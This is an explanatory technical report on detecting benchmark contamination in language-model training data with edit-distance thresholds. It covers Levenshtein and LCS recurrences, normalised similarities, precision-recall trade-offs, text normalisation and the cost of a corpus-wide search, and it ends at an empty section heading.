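# Edit-distance thresholds for detecting near-duplicate benchmark items in AI training data

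## Benchmark contamination and near-duplicates

The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. An edit-distance threshold is the largest distance, relative to the length of the texts, at which they count as copies. Developers of AI language models can use such a threshold to find test questions that have ended up in their training data, including questions that have been lightly reworded.

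A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers that developers use to score a model and compare it with others. MMLU holds multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GSM8K holds grade-school arithmetic word problems, and HumanEval holds 164 short programming problems with tests that a correct program must pass. A benchmark item is one such question or task, together with any answer options or reference solution. The training corpus is the text a model learns from. Much of it usually comes from web crawls, and it is far too large for anyone to read. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes a corpus of 22 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), a large part of it written by other models.

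A benchmark score is evidence of ability only if the model was not trained on the items or their answers. Contamination is the presence of benchmark items, or text that reveals their answers, in the training data. Decontamination means searching the training data for benchmark items and removing any matches.

### How test items get into a corpus

Contamination can be unintentional. The K2 Team lists three routes: web pages that quote benchmark items, synthetic training data built from benchmark problems, and public datasets that include a benchmark's test questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) adds teaching materials, solution write-ups, and deliberate training on benchmark items by developers who want to climb a leaderboard.

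Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, looked for benchmark items in web text using an exact-string search engine that covers 46 terabytes. They called an item "dirty" if at least 80% of its 50-character substrings occurred somewhere in the corpus. This lexical test is related to n-gram overlap and does not use edit distance. In DCLM-baseline, a large filtered web corpus, 27.7% of the MMLU questions they sampled were dirty. Among all the dirty items in that corpus, 82.6% appeared with the question and correct answer exactly as in the benchmark. Some items, such as the AIME mathematics competition problems, originally came from the web. Others had been copied into online quizzes or quoted as examples in blog posts and papers. The share of dirty items varied widely between crawls, and for GSM8K it was 0.2% in DCLM-baseline, 5.5% in a crawl from January 2025 and 0.8% in one from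 shortly afterwards.

Researchers have documented contamination by the other routes too. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, found that CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises generated by GPT-3.5, contained rephrased versions of 12.8% of the HumanEval problems. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found that the reinforcement-learning data of the open model Olmo 3 contained verbatim copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. Olmo 3's developers have since corrected the error.

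### What contamination does to a score

In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured the effect of contamination on accuracy using 2,048 new programming tasks. Each task had four candidate values, and the correct one was arbitrary and recorded only in a private list. Singh gave two copies of a model extra training, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, so that only one copy had seen the answer to any given task. Across two models and two programming languages, exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, and an advantage remained after Singh paraphrased the tasks. The unexposed copies could only guess, so their accuracy stayed near 25%. The size of the effect may well be different on ordinary benchmarks, where a model solves many items unaided.

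Evidence from released models is less controlled but more dramatic. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) let four public base models (models that have had only the first, broad stage of training) continue writing after answering a test question. They then counted how many other items from the same benchmark each model wrote out in full, including the answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval. When Qin and colleagues marked every reproduced item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. Some of those items the model could have solved without having seen them, so the detected items can have added at most 16.6 points to its average.

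OpenAI reported much weaker effects for its earlier models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) judged GPT-3 to be relatively insensitive to contamination, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) found very little effect on GPT-4's results in professional and academic exams. Both analyses compared the full score with the score on items that a matching rule had not flagged. If the rule misses copies and flags uncontaminated items, the two sets will be more alike than they should be, and the comparison will tend to understate the effect. The rule's accuracy therefore affects even the basic judgment of whether contamination is a problem.

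### From verbatim copy to translation

Copies of a benchmark item differ from the original to varying degrees. The table compares an invented item in the style of GSM8K with six texts that a training corpus might contain. The item has the answer 22 and reads, "A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 rolls before noon. How many rolls are left?" The distance is the Levenshtein distance in words, which is the smallest number of single-word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other, ignoring capitals, punctuation and line breaks. Edit similarity is 1 minus the ratio of that distance to the number of words in the longer text. The longer text has 20 words in every row.

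| Kind of copy | Text in the corpus | Distance | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 rolls before noon. How many rolls are left? | 0 | 1.00 |
| Reformatted | a baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 rolls before noon / how many rolls are left | 0 | 1.00 |
| A few words changed | A baker fills 6 trays with 12 buns each and sells 50 buns before lunch. How many buns are left? | 4 | 0.80 |
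| Template variant | A baker fills 8 trays with 15 rolls each and sells 70 rolls before noon. How many rolls are left? | 3 | 0.85 |
| Full paraphrase | Six trays leave the oven, a dozen rolls apiece. Customers have bought fifty by midday. What number remains? | 19 | 0.05 |
| Translation | Ein Bäcker füllt 6 Bleche mit je 12 Brötchen und verkauft bis Mittag 50 davon. Wie viele bleiben übrig? | 19 | 0.05 |

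A plain search for a benchmark item's original string misses copies that have been reformatted. Xu and colleagues found an MMLU question on a website with its options labeled A to D, while their copy of the benchmark numbers them 0 to 3. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of French and English models, also reports that a search for the raw MMLU questions missed some leaked copies because the web versions were formatted differently.

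A near-duplicate differs from a benchmark item by a small number of character or word edits, as in the middle rows of the table. The template variant is closer to the original in spelling than the version about buns, but its answer is 50, so a model that memorised it would get the benchmark item wrong. It still gives a model practice in the solution method. Whether it counts as contamination depends on the definition, which has to be settled before any error rate can be interpreted.

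Paraphrases and translations are semantic duplicates, which pose the same task in almost entirely different wording. Yang and colleagues give an example from GSM8K in which "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" becomes "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day." The rest of the item is reworded to a similar extent, so a search for shared ten-word sequences finds nothing. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) also counts the document from which an item was drawn and later discussion of the benchmark as forms of contamination, though neither is a copy of the item, and each inflates scores through a different mechanism and to a different degree.

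### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A pair of texts counts as a match if its similarity is at or above the threshold. Suppose the corpus holds the six texts in the table and a seventh, an unrelated but similarly worded exercise: "A baker fills 9 trays with 12 loaves each and sells all loaves before noon. How many loaves are sold?" It differs from the benchmark item in six words, which gives an edit similarity of 0.70. If contamination means the same question with the same answer, in any wording or language, then five of the seven texts are contamination. The exceptions are the template variant and the loaves exercise.

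A threshold of 0.8 flags four texts: the verbatim copy, the reformatted copy, the version about buns and the template variant. The template variant is a false positive because it isn't contamination under the definition used here. The paraphrase and the translation are false negatives, contaminated pairs that the threshold misses. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are contamination, here 3 of 4. Recall is the share of contaminated pairs that the threshold flags, here 3 of 5. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removes the false positive but also misses the version about buns, so precision rises to 2 of 2 and recall falls to 2 of 5. Lowering it to 0.7 adds only the loaves exercise, another false positive, so precision falls to 3 of 5 and recall stays at 3 of 5. If template variants count as contamination, the 0.8 threshold has a precision of 4 of 4 and a recall of 4 of 6.

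A false positive removes training text unnecessarily. Brown and colleagues at first deleted any document that shared a single passage with a test item, but stopped because this penalised long documents such as books. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic-centred model, reports that Quranic verses, hadith and stock instructions occur both in benchmarks and in thousands of ordinary documents. The most frequent of these passages matched 11,485 documents, which were kept only because the matches were reviewed before deletion. A rule that matches only near-exact copies removes little text. The K2 Team removed 88,625 whole documents under such a rule, but the matches made up at most 0.026% of the documents in any of its datasets.

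A false negative leaves a score inflated, and usually nobody notices. That may justify accepting more false positives, especially when the goal is to measure leakage without deleting anything. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) describes a contamination check that accepted any shared run of 6 to 13 tokens, where earlier work had looked for runs of 13, expressly to raise recall while tolerating more false positives.

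### N-gram rules and current practice

That check is an example of n-gram overlap, which tests whether two texts share a run of n consecutive words or tokens. Most published decontamination works this way, following the pattern of two early rules from OpenAI. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues lowercased the text, stripped the punctuation and searched for runs of 13 words common to a training document and a test item. They cut out each match with a window of 200 characters around it, discarded leftover pieces shorter than 200 characters, and dropped a whole document only if it had split into more than ten pieces. They ignored runs that matched more than ten training documents, since most of these were stock phrases or legal boilerplate. A bug made the filter fail on long documents, but retraining the model would have cost too much.

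For GPT-4, OpenAI removed all spaces and symbols, drew three random 50-character substrings from each test item, and counted the item as contaminated if any of them occurred in the training data. It then recomputed the scores without the contaminated items. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that the method produces false positives, and also false negatives when the two texts differ slightly. For example, both rules miss the version of the baker's problem about buns. Its longest unbroken run in common with the original is seven words, and every 50-character stretch of the original, with spaces removed, includes the second "rolls", which the buns version replaces.

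Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed what nine model releases, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5, disclose about decontamination. Every method that a release names is lexical, meaning it compares spelling. Gemini 2.5's report mentions a semantic method without naming it. The reported n-gram lengths range from 10 for DeepSeek-R1 to 20 for Claude Opus 4.5, and 13 is the most common. Edit distance does not appear in the survey. Newer releases often disclose nothing or refer back to older ones.

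Two reports from November 2026 widen the range of cut-offs. The K2 Team and the developers of *Jais 3* both used decon, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI that looks for shared runs of 8 tokens, extends each match as far as it goes, and gives rare runs more weight in the final score. The K2 Team removed documents that scored 0.85 or higher, while the *Jais 3* developers kept the tool's default of 0.8. Neither report explains how its cut-off relates to precision or recall.

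Under an n-gram rule, a changed word breaks every run that contains it, so a few scattered changes can hide an otherwise identical text. With edit distance, each changed word counts as one edit wherever it falls, and the words around it still match. It is less certain how many extra copies this tolerance would find in a real corpus. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) gives an indication from a related method, a search that accepts approximate matches of 10-token strings. Exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 benchmark items, and the approximate search flagged 36 more. Edit distance also gives a graded score, while a plain n-gram rule gives only yes or no, so a developer can rank the pairs by similarity, read the ones just above and below the threshold, and adjust it.

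## How Levenshtein and LCS distance work

Both distances treat a text as a string, a sequence of symbols that can be characters, words or tokens. LCS distance allows only insertions and deletions, while Levenshtein distance also allows substitutions. LCS stands for longest common subsequence, the longest sequence of symbols that occurs in both strings in the same order, with or without other symbols in between. For "sold" and "sells", it is "sl".

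These distances long predate language models. Wagner and Fischer (1974), in *The String-to-String Correction Problem*, had spelling correction in mind, and Berger, Waterman and Yu (2020), in *Levenshtein Distance, Sequence Comparison and Biological Database Search*, describe the central role of Levenshtein distance in searches for similar DNA and protein sequences. The names are not always consistent. The textbook chapter *Serial Computations of Levenshtein Distances* defines a "simple form" of Levenshtein distance that allows only insertions and deletions, which this report calls LCS distance. The two distances can differ by a factor of two, so the definition behind any published number is worth checking.

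### The two recurrences

Trying every possible sequence of edits would take far too long. Wagner and Fischer instead work up from short prefixes of the two strings to the whole strings. Let x have m symbols and y have n symbols, and let D(i, j) be the Levenshtein distance between the first i symbols of x and the first j symbols of y. Reducing i symbols to nothing takes i deletions, so D(i, 0) = i, and in the same way D(0, j) = j. In every other case D(i, j) is the smallest of three numbers:

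- D(i − 1, j) + 1, which deletes the i-th symbol of x
- D(i, j − 1) + 1, which inserts the j-th symbol of y
- D(i − 1, j − 1) if the i-th symbol of x equals the j-th symbol of y, and D(i − 1, j − 1) + 1 if a substitution is needed

Three options are enough because edits never reorder symbols. If we draw a line from each symbol of x that survives, changed or unchanged, to the symbol of y that it becomes, no two lines cross. If the last symbols of the two prefixes were on separate lines, those lines would cross. So either one line joins them (the third option), or at least one of them has no line, which means it was deleted if it is in x or inserted if it is in y (the first two options).

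The table below shows D for "sold" and "sells". The top row and left column come from the boundary rule, and every other cell depends on the cells above it, to its left, and diagonally up and to the left.

| | (empty) | s | e | l | l | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| s | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| o | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| l | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| d | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

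In the row for "l" and the column for the first "l" of "sells", the symbols match, so the cell copies the 1 diagonally above it. In the bottom right corner, "d" and "s" differ, so the cell adds 1 to the smallest of its neighbours, which are 3 above, 2 to the left and 2 on the diagonal. The result, 3, is the Levenshtein distance. One set of three edits is to change "o" to "e", change "d" to "l" and add an "s".

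Wagner and Fischer also give a procedure that recovers a shortest set of edits by walking back from the bottom right corner of the table. For a benchmark item and a suspected copy, this list can be more useful than the count because it shows whether the changes are to the numbers or the wording. The table has (m + 1)(n + 1) cells, so the running time grows with the product of the two lengths, which is quadratic for texts of equal length. According to *Edit Distance Approximation* (Gorbachev, 2026), no exact algorithm can improve on that exponent unless a standard hypothesis in complexity theory is false.

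For the longest common subsequence, *Serial Computations of Levenshtein Distances* gives a similar recurrence. Let L(i, j) be the length of the longest common subsequence of the two prefixes. Then:

- L(i, j) = 0 if i or j is 0
- L(i, j) = L(i − 1, j − 1) + 1 if the i-th symbol of x equals the j-th symbol of y
- L(i, j) is the larger of L(i − 1, j) and L(i, j − 1) if they differ

The LCS distance is m + n − 2L(m, n), because every symbol of x outside the common subsequence must be deleted and every symbol of y outside it must be inserted. Turning "sold" into "sells" takes 4 + 5 − 2 × 2 = 5 edits, which delete "o" and "d" and insert "e", "l" and "s". Wagner and Fischer get the same number from their first recurrence by counting a substitution as 2.

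### How far apart the two distances can be

Changing "Alice has 8 pens" to "Alice has 5 pens" takes one substitution, so the Levenshtein distance between them is 1. LCS distance doesn't allow substitutions, so the "8" must be deleted and the "5" inserted, which makes the distance 2.

Levenshtein distance is never greater than LCS distance, because it also allows every insertion and deletion that LCS distance allows. LCS distance is never more than twice Levenshtein distance, because one deletion and one insertion have the same effect as a substitution. The two distances are equal when one text only adds material to the other, and LCS distance is exactly double in the pens example.

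A program that computes LCS distance can also compute Levenshtein distance. Bhattacharya, Dey and colleagues (2024), in *Many Flavors of Edit Distance*, describe a construction by Alexander Tiskin that adds a special character after every symbol of both strings. The LCS distance between the padded strings is then twice the Levenshtein distance between the originals. A substitution still takes one deletion and one insertion, because the special character stays in place, while inserting or deleting a symbol now also requires inserting or deleting its special character.

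Neither distance has an operation for moving text, so turning "ab" into "ba" takes two edits under both. If two neighbouring options in a multiple-choice question have ten words each and no words in common, swapping them takes 20 word edits under either distance.

### Metric properties and ruling out pairs

A distance d is a metric if it meets three conditions for all strings x, y and z:

- d(x, y) = 0 exactly when x = y
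- d(x, y) = d(y, x)
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), the triangle inequality

Levenshtein and LCS distance are both metrics. The distance between two strings is zero exactly when they are identical, because any difference needs at least one edit. It is the same in both directions, because reversing a sequence of edits swaps insertions and deletions without changing the number of edits. The distance from x to z is at most the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z, because editing x into y and then y into z is one way to turn x into z.

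The triangle inequality can rule out some pairs without filling in a table. Rearranged, it gives d(x, z) ≥ d(y, z) − d(x, y). Suppose a training passage is 5 edits from one benchmark item, and that item is 60 edits from a second. The passage must then be at least 55 edits from the second item. If the threshold allows at most 20 edits, that pair can be skipped. The distance between the two items has to be computed only once, however many passages there are.

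The triangle inequality works well when one of the known distances is small. If the passage is 70 edits from the first item and the first is 72 from the second, the lower bound on the passage's distance from the second is 2, which is too low to rule out a match. Most passages in a training corpus resemble no benchmark item, so the inequality alone probably won't remove many pairs.

A bound based on the texts' lengths takes less computation and is usually more useful. Each insertion or deletion changes the length by one and a substitution doesn't change it, so both distances are at least the difference between the lengths. If the threshold is 0.8 on Levenshtein similarity, with the longer length as the divisor, as in the baker example above, a text of 100 characters can match only texts of between 80 and 125 characters. An item quoted word for word in a web page of 5,000 characters therefore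 scores far below the threshold when compared with the whole page, so a search has to compare the item with passages of roughly its own length.

Edits can have different weights. A developer who wants to separate template variants from other near-duplicates might give a changed digit more weight than a changed letter. Gorbachev notes that the weighted distance is still a metric if the weights are symmetric and satisfy the triangle inequality. If insertions and deletions each still have a weight of 1, raising the weight of a substitution above 2 has no further effect, because deleting the old digit and inserting the new one adds only 2 to the distance. The developer would also have to raise the weights for inserting and deleting digits.

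### Shared beginnings and endings

Removing a shared beginning from two texts does not change their Levenshtein or LCS distance. For any strings p, a and b, d(pa, pb) = d(a, b), where d is either distance and pa means p followed by a.

One half of the proof is immediate. Any edits that turn a into b also turn pa into pb if p is left alone, so d(pa, pb) ≤ d(a, b). For the other half it is enough to remove one shared symbol c at a time and show that d(a, b) ≤ d(ca, cb). Take a cheapest set of edits from ca to cb and draw the lines between surviving symbols as before. There are three possibilities:

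- A line joins the two opening c's. Removing both leaves a way to turn a into b at the same cost.
- Neither opening c has a line. One is a deletion and the other an insertion, so removing both saves 2.
- Only one opening c has a line, say the one in ca, and it leads to a later symbol of cb. The opening c of cb is then an insertion. Removing both c's saves that insertion, and the later symbol, which has lost its partner, becomes an insertion instead. The cost does not rise.

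The two opening c's cannot each have a line to a later symbol of the other string, because those lines would cross. So turning a into b never takes more edits than turning ca into cb, and repeating this step for every symbol of p completes the proof. Reversing both strings changes neither distance, so d(as, bs) = d(a, b) for any shared ending s.

In the pens example, both sentences start with "Alice has " and end with " pens". Removing these parts leaves "8" and "5", which shrinks the table from 17 by 17 to 2 by 2. The shared beginning must be removed before looking for a shared ending, or the same symbols could be removed twice. For example, "ana" and "anana" both start and end with "ana", but removing it from the start of each leaves nothing of the first string to match at the end.

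Calculating the similarity still requires the original lengths. The pens sentences have a similarity of 1 − 1/16, or about 0.94, but dividing by the length of the remainder gives 1 − 1/1, or 0. In the baker example, the original and the version about buns share their first seven words and their last two, which leaves 11 words and 4 edits. Dividing by 11 would give a similarity of 0.64 instead of the correct 0.80, so a program with this mistake would miss the copy at a threshold of 0.8.

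A passage shared at the start or end of two texts adds to their length without adding to the distance between them. It therefore raises their similarity, even if they are unrelated questions that open with the same instructions.

### From a distance to a similarity

Ten edits are a lot in a sentence and very little in a page, so a threshold needs a distance that takes length into account. There are three common ways to do this, each giving a number from 0 to 1:

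- Levenshtein distance divided by the longer length
- LCS distance divided by the sum of the two lengths
- 1 minus the length of the longest common subsequence divided by the longer length

Bhattacharya and colleagues use the first two as their standard definitions. The third appears in a Java library, and Debatty's documentation, *Class MetricLCS*, credits it to notes by Daniel Bakkelund. For all three, edit similarity is 1 minus the normalised distance.

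All three similarities are 0.94 for the pens sentences, but in general they can differ, and their order is always the same. Let n be the longer length, m the shorter, and L the length of the longest common subsequence. The third similarity is L/n. The second is 2L/(m + n), which is at least as large because m is at most n. The first is at most the third, because Levenshtein edits leave at most L symbols unchanged, so at least n − L symbols of the longer text need an edit. A threshold of 0.8 on the similarity from LCS distance over the summed lengths therefore flags every pair that 0.8 on the similarity from Levenshtein distance over the longer length flags, and possibly more.

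A cut-off taken from one project may be much stricter or looser in another that uses a different formula. Suppose a website copies a 100-character benchmark item and adds 50 characters of introduction. The Levenshtein and LCS distances are both 50, but dividing Levenshtein distance by the longer length gives a similarity of 1 − 50/150, or 0.67, while dividing LCS distance by the summed lengths gives 1 − 50/250, or 0.80. Similarly, if the two ten-word options from the earlier example change places in a 60-word question, the 20 edits give 0.67 under the first formula and 0.83 under the second.

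### Which normalised forms are metrics

Dividing the distance by a length can break the triangle inequality, even though the undivided distance satisfies it. The strings "ab", "aba" and "ba" show this. Going from "ab" to "ba" through "aba" takes one insertion and one deletion.

| Pair | Levenshtein over longer length | LCS distance over summed lengths | 1 minus LCS over longer length |
|---|---|---|---|
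| "ab" and "aba" | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| "aba" and "ba" | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| The two steps added | 2/3 | 2/5 | 2/3 |
| "ab" and "ba" directly | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the first two forms, the direct distance is greater than the sum of the two steps, so neither is a metric. The two steps through "aba" add up to less because "aba" is longer, so each edit is divided by a larger number. In the third form, the direct distance is smaller than the sum.

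One triple proves nothing about the rest, but the third form does satisfy the triangle inequality for all strings. The proof starts from the inequality for LCS distance itself. Write L(x, y) for the length of the longest common subsequence of x and y, and |y| for the length of y. Putting the formula for LCS distance into its triangle inequality and simplifying gives

L(x, y) + L(y, z) ≤ |y| + L(x, z).

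We want to prove that L(x, y)/max(|x|, |y|) + L(y, z)/max(|y|, |z|) ≤ 1 + L(x, z)/max(|x|, |z|). Suppose first that y is the longest of the three strings. Then both denominators on the left are |y|, and dividing the inequality above by |y| shows that their sum is at most 1 + L(x, z)/|y|. Since |y| ≥ max(|x|, |z|), the claim follows.

Otherwise x or z is the longest, and by symmetry we can assume it is x. Let M be the larger of |y| and |z|. By the inequality above, L(x, z) ≥ L(x, y) + L(y, z) − |y|. Substituting this bound on the right and cancelling L(x, y)/|x| leaves L(y, z) × (1/M − 1/|x|) ≤ 1 − |y|/|x| to prove. A common subsequence of y and z cannot be longer than M, so the left side is at most 1 − M/|x|, which is at most 1 − |y|/|x| because M ≥ |y|.

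Levenshtein distance also has normalised forms that are metrics. Fisman, Grogin and colleagues (2022), in *The Normalized Edit Distance with Uniform Operation Costs is a Metric*, compare three of them:

- Li and Liu's generalised edit distance is 2D/(|x| + |y| + D), where D is the Levenshtein distance.
- Marzal and Vidal's normalised edit distance divides the number of edits by the number of steps in the alignment, counting each unchanged symbol as a step, and takes the alignment with the lowest ratio.
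- De la Higuera and Micó's contextual edit distance divides each edit by the length of the string at that moment, using the longer of the strings just before and after the edit, and takes the sequence of edits with the lowest total.

Fisman and colleagues proved that the second of these is a metric when all edits have equal weight, which had been unclear for nearly three decades. On the three strings above, all three distances give 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, so the direct distance equals the sum of the other two. *Asymptotic Hausdorff and Language Similarity* (2026) still lists the same three as the main normalised variants.

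These normalized distances behave differently as a basis for thresholds. Two strings with no symbols in common, such as "aa" and "bb", have a distance of 1 under Marzal and Vidal's form but only 2/3 under Li and Liu's. If similarity is 1 minus distance, such strings can therefore have a similarity of 1/3 under Li and Liu's form. The contextual distance can make this similarity negative because it has no upper limit. The distance from the empty string to a string of i symbols is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/i, which keeps growing as i increases.

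For LCS distance, the documentation of the R function *LCS* gives another similarity, L/(m + n − L) when insertions and deletions cost 1, and states that the corresponding distance is a metric. That distance is Li and Liu's formula with LCS distance in place of Levenshtein distance. It ranks pairs in the same order as LCS distance divided by the summed lengths. If the similarity based on the summed lengths is s, the new similarity is s/(2 − s). A threshold of 0.8 on the first therefore flags the same pairs as a threshold of 2/3 on the second, although only the new distance is a metric.

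A threshold is still valid if the normalized distance violates the triangle inequality, because checking one pair against the threshold involves no third text. The inequality matters only when a program uses known distances to skip other pairs, and the program can do that with the raw distances, which are metrics. If similarity is defined as 1 minus the Levenshtein distance divided by the longer text's length n, a pair meets a similarity threshold t only if its distance is at most (1 − t) × n edits. The program can therefore skip any pair whose lower bound on the raw distance exceeds that number.

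### Characters, words or tokens

Levenshtein similarity can be higher in characters or in words, depending on the change. The pens sentences differ in 1 of 16 characters and 1 of 4 words, so their similarity, normalised by the longer length, is 0.94 in characters and 0.75 in words. Replacing "pens" with "watercolours" also changes one word in four, so the word similarity is again 0.75, but it takes 10 character edits and the longer sentence has 24 characters, so the character similarity is 0.58.

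Comparing texts by character suits copies with typing errors, changed plurals or different punctuation, since a word with one wrong letter still matches in all its other letters. Comparing by word suits copies in which someone has swapped in synonyms, because each replacement adds 1 to the distance however long the new word is. Neither unit measures meaning, so inserting "not" can reverse a question while adding 1 to the distance in words, or 4 in characters if you count its space.

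Word units are coarse on short texts. When both texts have four words, the only possible similarities are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so only an exact match meets a threshold of 0.8. Word-level results also depend on how the text is split into words. "Part-time" may be one word or two, and Chinese and Japanese are normally written without spaces between words.

Tokens are convenient because a training corpus is often already tokenized, and there are fewer tokens than characters. But different models divide text differently, so a threshold in tokens is specific to one tokenizer. The example above has a similarity of 0.75 if the tokenizer keeps "watercolours" whole, but 0.60 (two edits in five tokens) if it splits the word into "water" and "colours". A leading space or a capital letter can also produce a different token for the same word.

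### Case, spacing, Unicode and LaTeX

Most search programs clean up both texts before comparing them, a step called text normalisation (unrelated to dividing by a length). This step can change the score more than the choice of distance does. "How many rolls are left?" and the same question in capitals share only the "H", the four spaces and the question mark, so their character-level Levenshtein similarity is 1 − 18/24, or 0.25. Converting both to lower case raises it to 1.

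Spacing matters most for code. If a line of Python begins with four spaces in one copy and a tab in another, the two copies differ by four character edits, and these add up quickly in a short function. Standardizing the indents removes the difference. Deleting all spaces also removes it, but erases the indentation that shows which lines belong to a loop.

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, allows more than one encoding of some letters. The "ä" in "Bäcker" can be a single code point or an "a" followed by a combining mark. The two look the same but have a Levenshtein distance of 2 in code points and an LCS distance of 3. Converting both to NFC, a standard composed form defined by Unicode, makes them identical. NFC does not unify other similar-looking characters, such as curly and straight quotation marks, so these need a separate rule. A more aggressive form, NFKC,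 also converts a non-breaking space to an ordinary one, but it changes "x²" to "x2", which is a different expression.

Mathematics written in LaTeX, the typesetting language of most mathematical papers, can differ even more. Changing "\frac{1}{2}" (11 characters) to "1/2" (3 characters) takes 9 edits, a similarity of 0.18 for the same number. Converting common commands to a plain form before the comparison helps, but most formulas can be written in many ways, and no short list of rules will cover them all. Option labels also add edits. The MMLU question that Xu and colleagues found with options labelled A to D instead of 0 to 3 needs four edits for the labels alone, unless the program strips them first.

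Normalisation can also remove differences that matter. Stripping punctuation turns 1.5 into 15 and −3 into 3, and it makes "a < b" identical to "a > b". A distance of 0 then means only that the cleaned texts are the same. Keeping the original texts next to the cleaned ones helps reviewers see what normalisation removed from a flagged pair.

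## Searching a training corpus for near-copies

A benchmark item quoted word for word in a long page has a very low Levenshtein similarity to the whole page because of the length bound described above. For a 300-character item in a 20,000-character page, the similarity is 0.015 when the distance is divided by the longer length.

A 20,000-character page that quotes a 300-character benchmark item will almost always get the same score as an unrelated page of the same length. The distance equals the difference in length whenever the item's characters all occur in the page in the right order, even with other text between them. If both texts are random sequences of the same 37 symbols (26 letters, ten digits and the space) with the same frequencies, finding the whole item in order takes about 37 × 300 = 11,100 characters on average. Rare symbols take longer to turn up, but the item contains fewer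 of them, so each of the 37 symbols adds about 300 characters to the search. A page of 20,000 characters is therefore almost always long enough to contain the item's characters in order by chance.

### Windows and free ends

One remedy is to slide a window of 300 characters along the document and compare the item with each window. If the window moves one character at a time, it lands exactly on every copy of that length. A longer stride requires fewer comparisons but introduces an error. A window that starts r characters late misses the first r characters of the copy and includes r characters of other text at the end, which can add 2r edits. With a stride of 30, the nearest window is at most 15 characters off, so the similarity of a verbatim copy can fall from 1 to 0.9. Copies that are longer or shorter than the window cause a similar error.

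Alignment with free ends, a method usually credited to Peter Sellers, avoids both errors by letting the match start and end anywhere in the document. It fills in the table from the previous section with two changes. Let x be the item and y the document:

- The top row is all zeros, so D(0, j) = 0 instead of j. Skipping the text before the match then costs nothing.
- The result is the smallest number in the bottom row instead of the number in the bottom right corner, so the text after the match costs nothing either.

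Each cell D(i, j) now holds the smallest distance between the first i symbols of the item and any passage ending at the j-th symbol of the document. Backurs and Indyk (2014), in *Edit Distance Cannot Be Computed in Strongly Subquadratic Time*, call the result the pattern matching distance. The table below shows the search for "bun" in "abound".

| | (empty) | a | b | o | u | n | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
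| (empty) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| u | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| n | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The smallest number in the bottom row is 1, in the column for "n". Tracing back from that cell to the top row shows that the passage starts at "b", so it is "boun", which becomes "bun" when the "o" is deleted. The ordinary distance between "bun" and the whole of "abound" is 3. A program can work through the document one column at a time, keeping only the latest column in memory, and then return to the places where it found a match.

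The length of the passage isn't known in advance, which affects how edit distance is converted to similarity. Dividing the distance by the item's length is simplest, and a threshold of 0.8 then allows up to 60 edits for a 300-character item. Dividing by the longer of the item and the passage allows up to 75 edits if they are all insertions, because the passage is then 375 characters long and 1 − 75/375 = 0.8.

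### The cost of a full search

A corpus of 10^13 characters is about 10 terabytes of English text. Free-end alignment of one 300-character item against it fills 301 × 10^13 cells, or about 3 × 10^15. A processor core that fills a billion cells a second would need 35 days for that item and about 950 years for a benchmark of 10,000 such items.

Setting a maximum distance k reduces the number of table cells a program has to compute. In an end-to-end comparison, each insertion or deletion moves the alignment one cell away from the main diagonal or back toward it, so an alignment with at most k edits stays within k cells of the diagonal. If the texts are equally long, every step away from the diagonal needs a step back, so the alignment stays within k/2 cells. For two texts of 300 characters, a threshold of 0.8 (k = 60) leaves 17,431 of the 90,601 cells, or 19%, and a threshold of 0.95 (k = 15)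 leaves 5%.

The Landau–Vishkin algorithm, which Gorbachev describes as the classic result for small distances, reduces the time further, making it proportional to N + k², where N is the total length of the two texts. It records how far it can get along each diagonal with 0, 1, 2 and more edits, and skips each matching stretch in a single step. With k = 60, that is about 600 + 3,600 = 4,200 steps, though each step is more complicated than filling a cell.

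With free ends, the match can start anywhere, so there is no single main diagonal. Numbers never decrease along any diagonal, so if all the cells below some row exceed k, the program needs to go at most one row further down in the next column. If unrelated text needs about six edits per ten characters of the item, the count passes 60 after roughly 100 of the 300 rows, and the program can skip about two thirds of the table.

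| Method | Cells for one 300-character item in 10^13 characters |
|---|---|
| Windows, stride of 1 | 9 × 10^17 |
| Windows, stride of 30 | 3 × 10^16 |
| Free ends | 3 × 10^15 |
| Free ends, at most 60 edits | about 10^15 |

Even the last row means 12 days on one core for one item.

### Edit distance after the refutation of SETH

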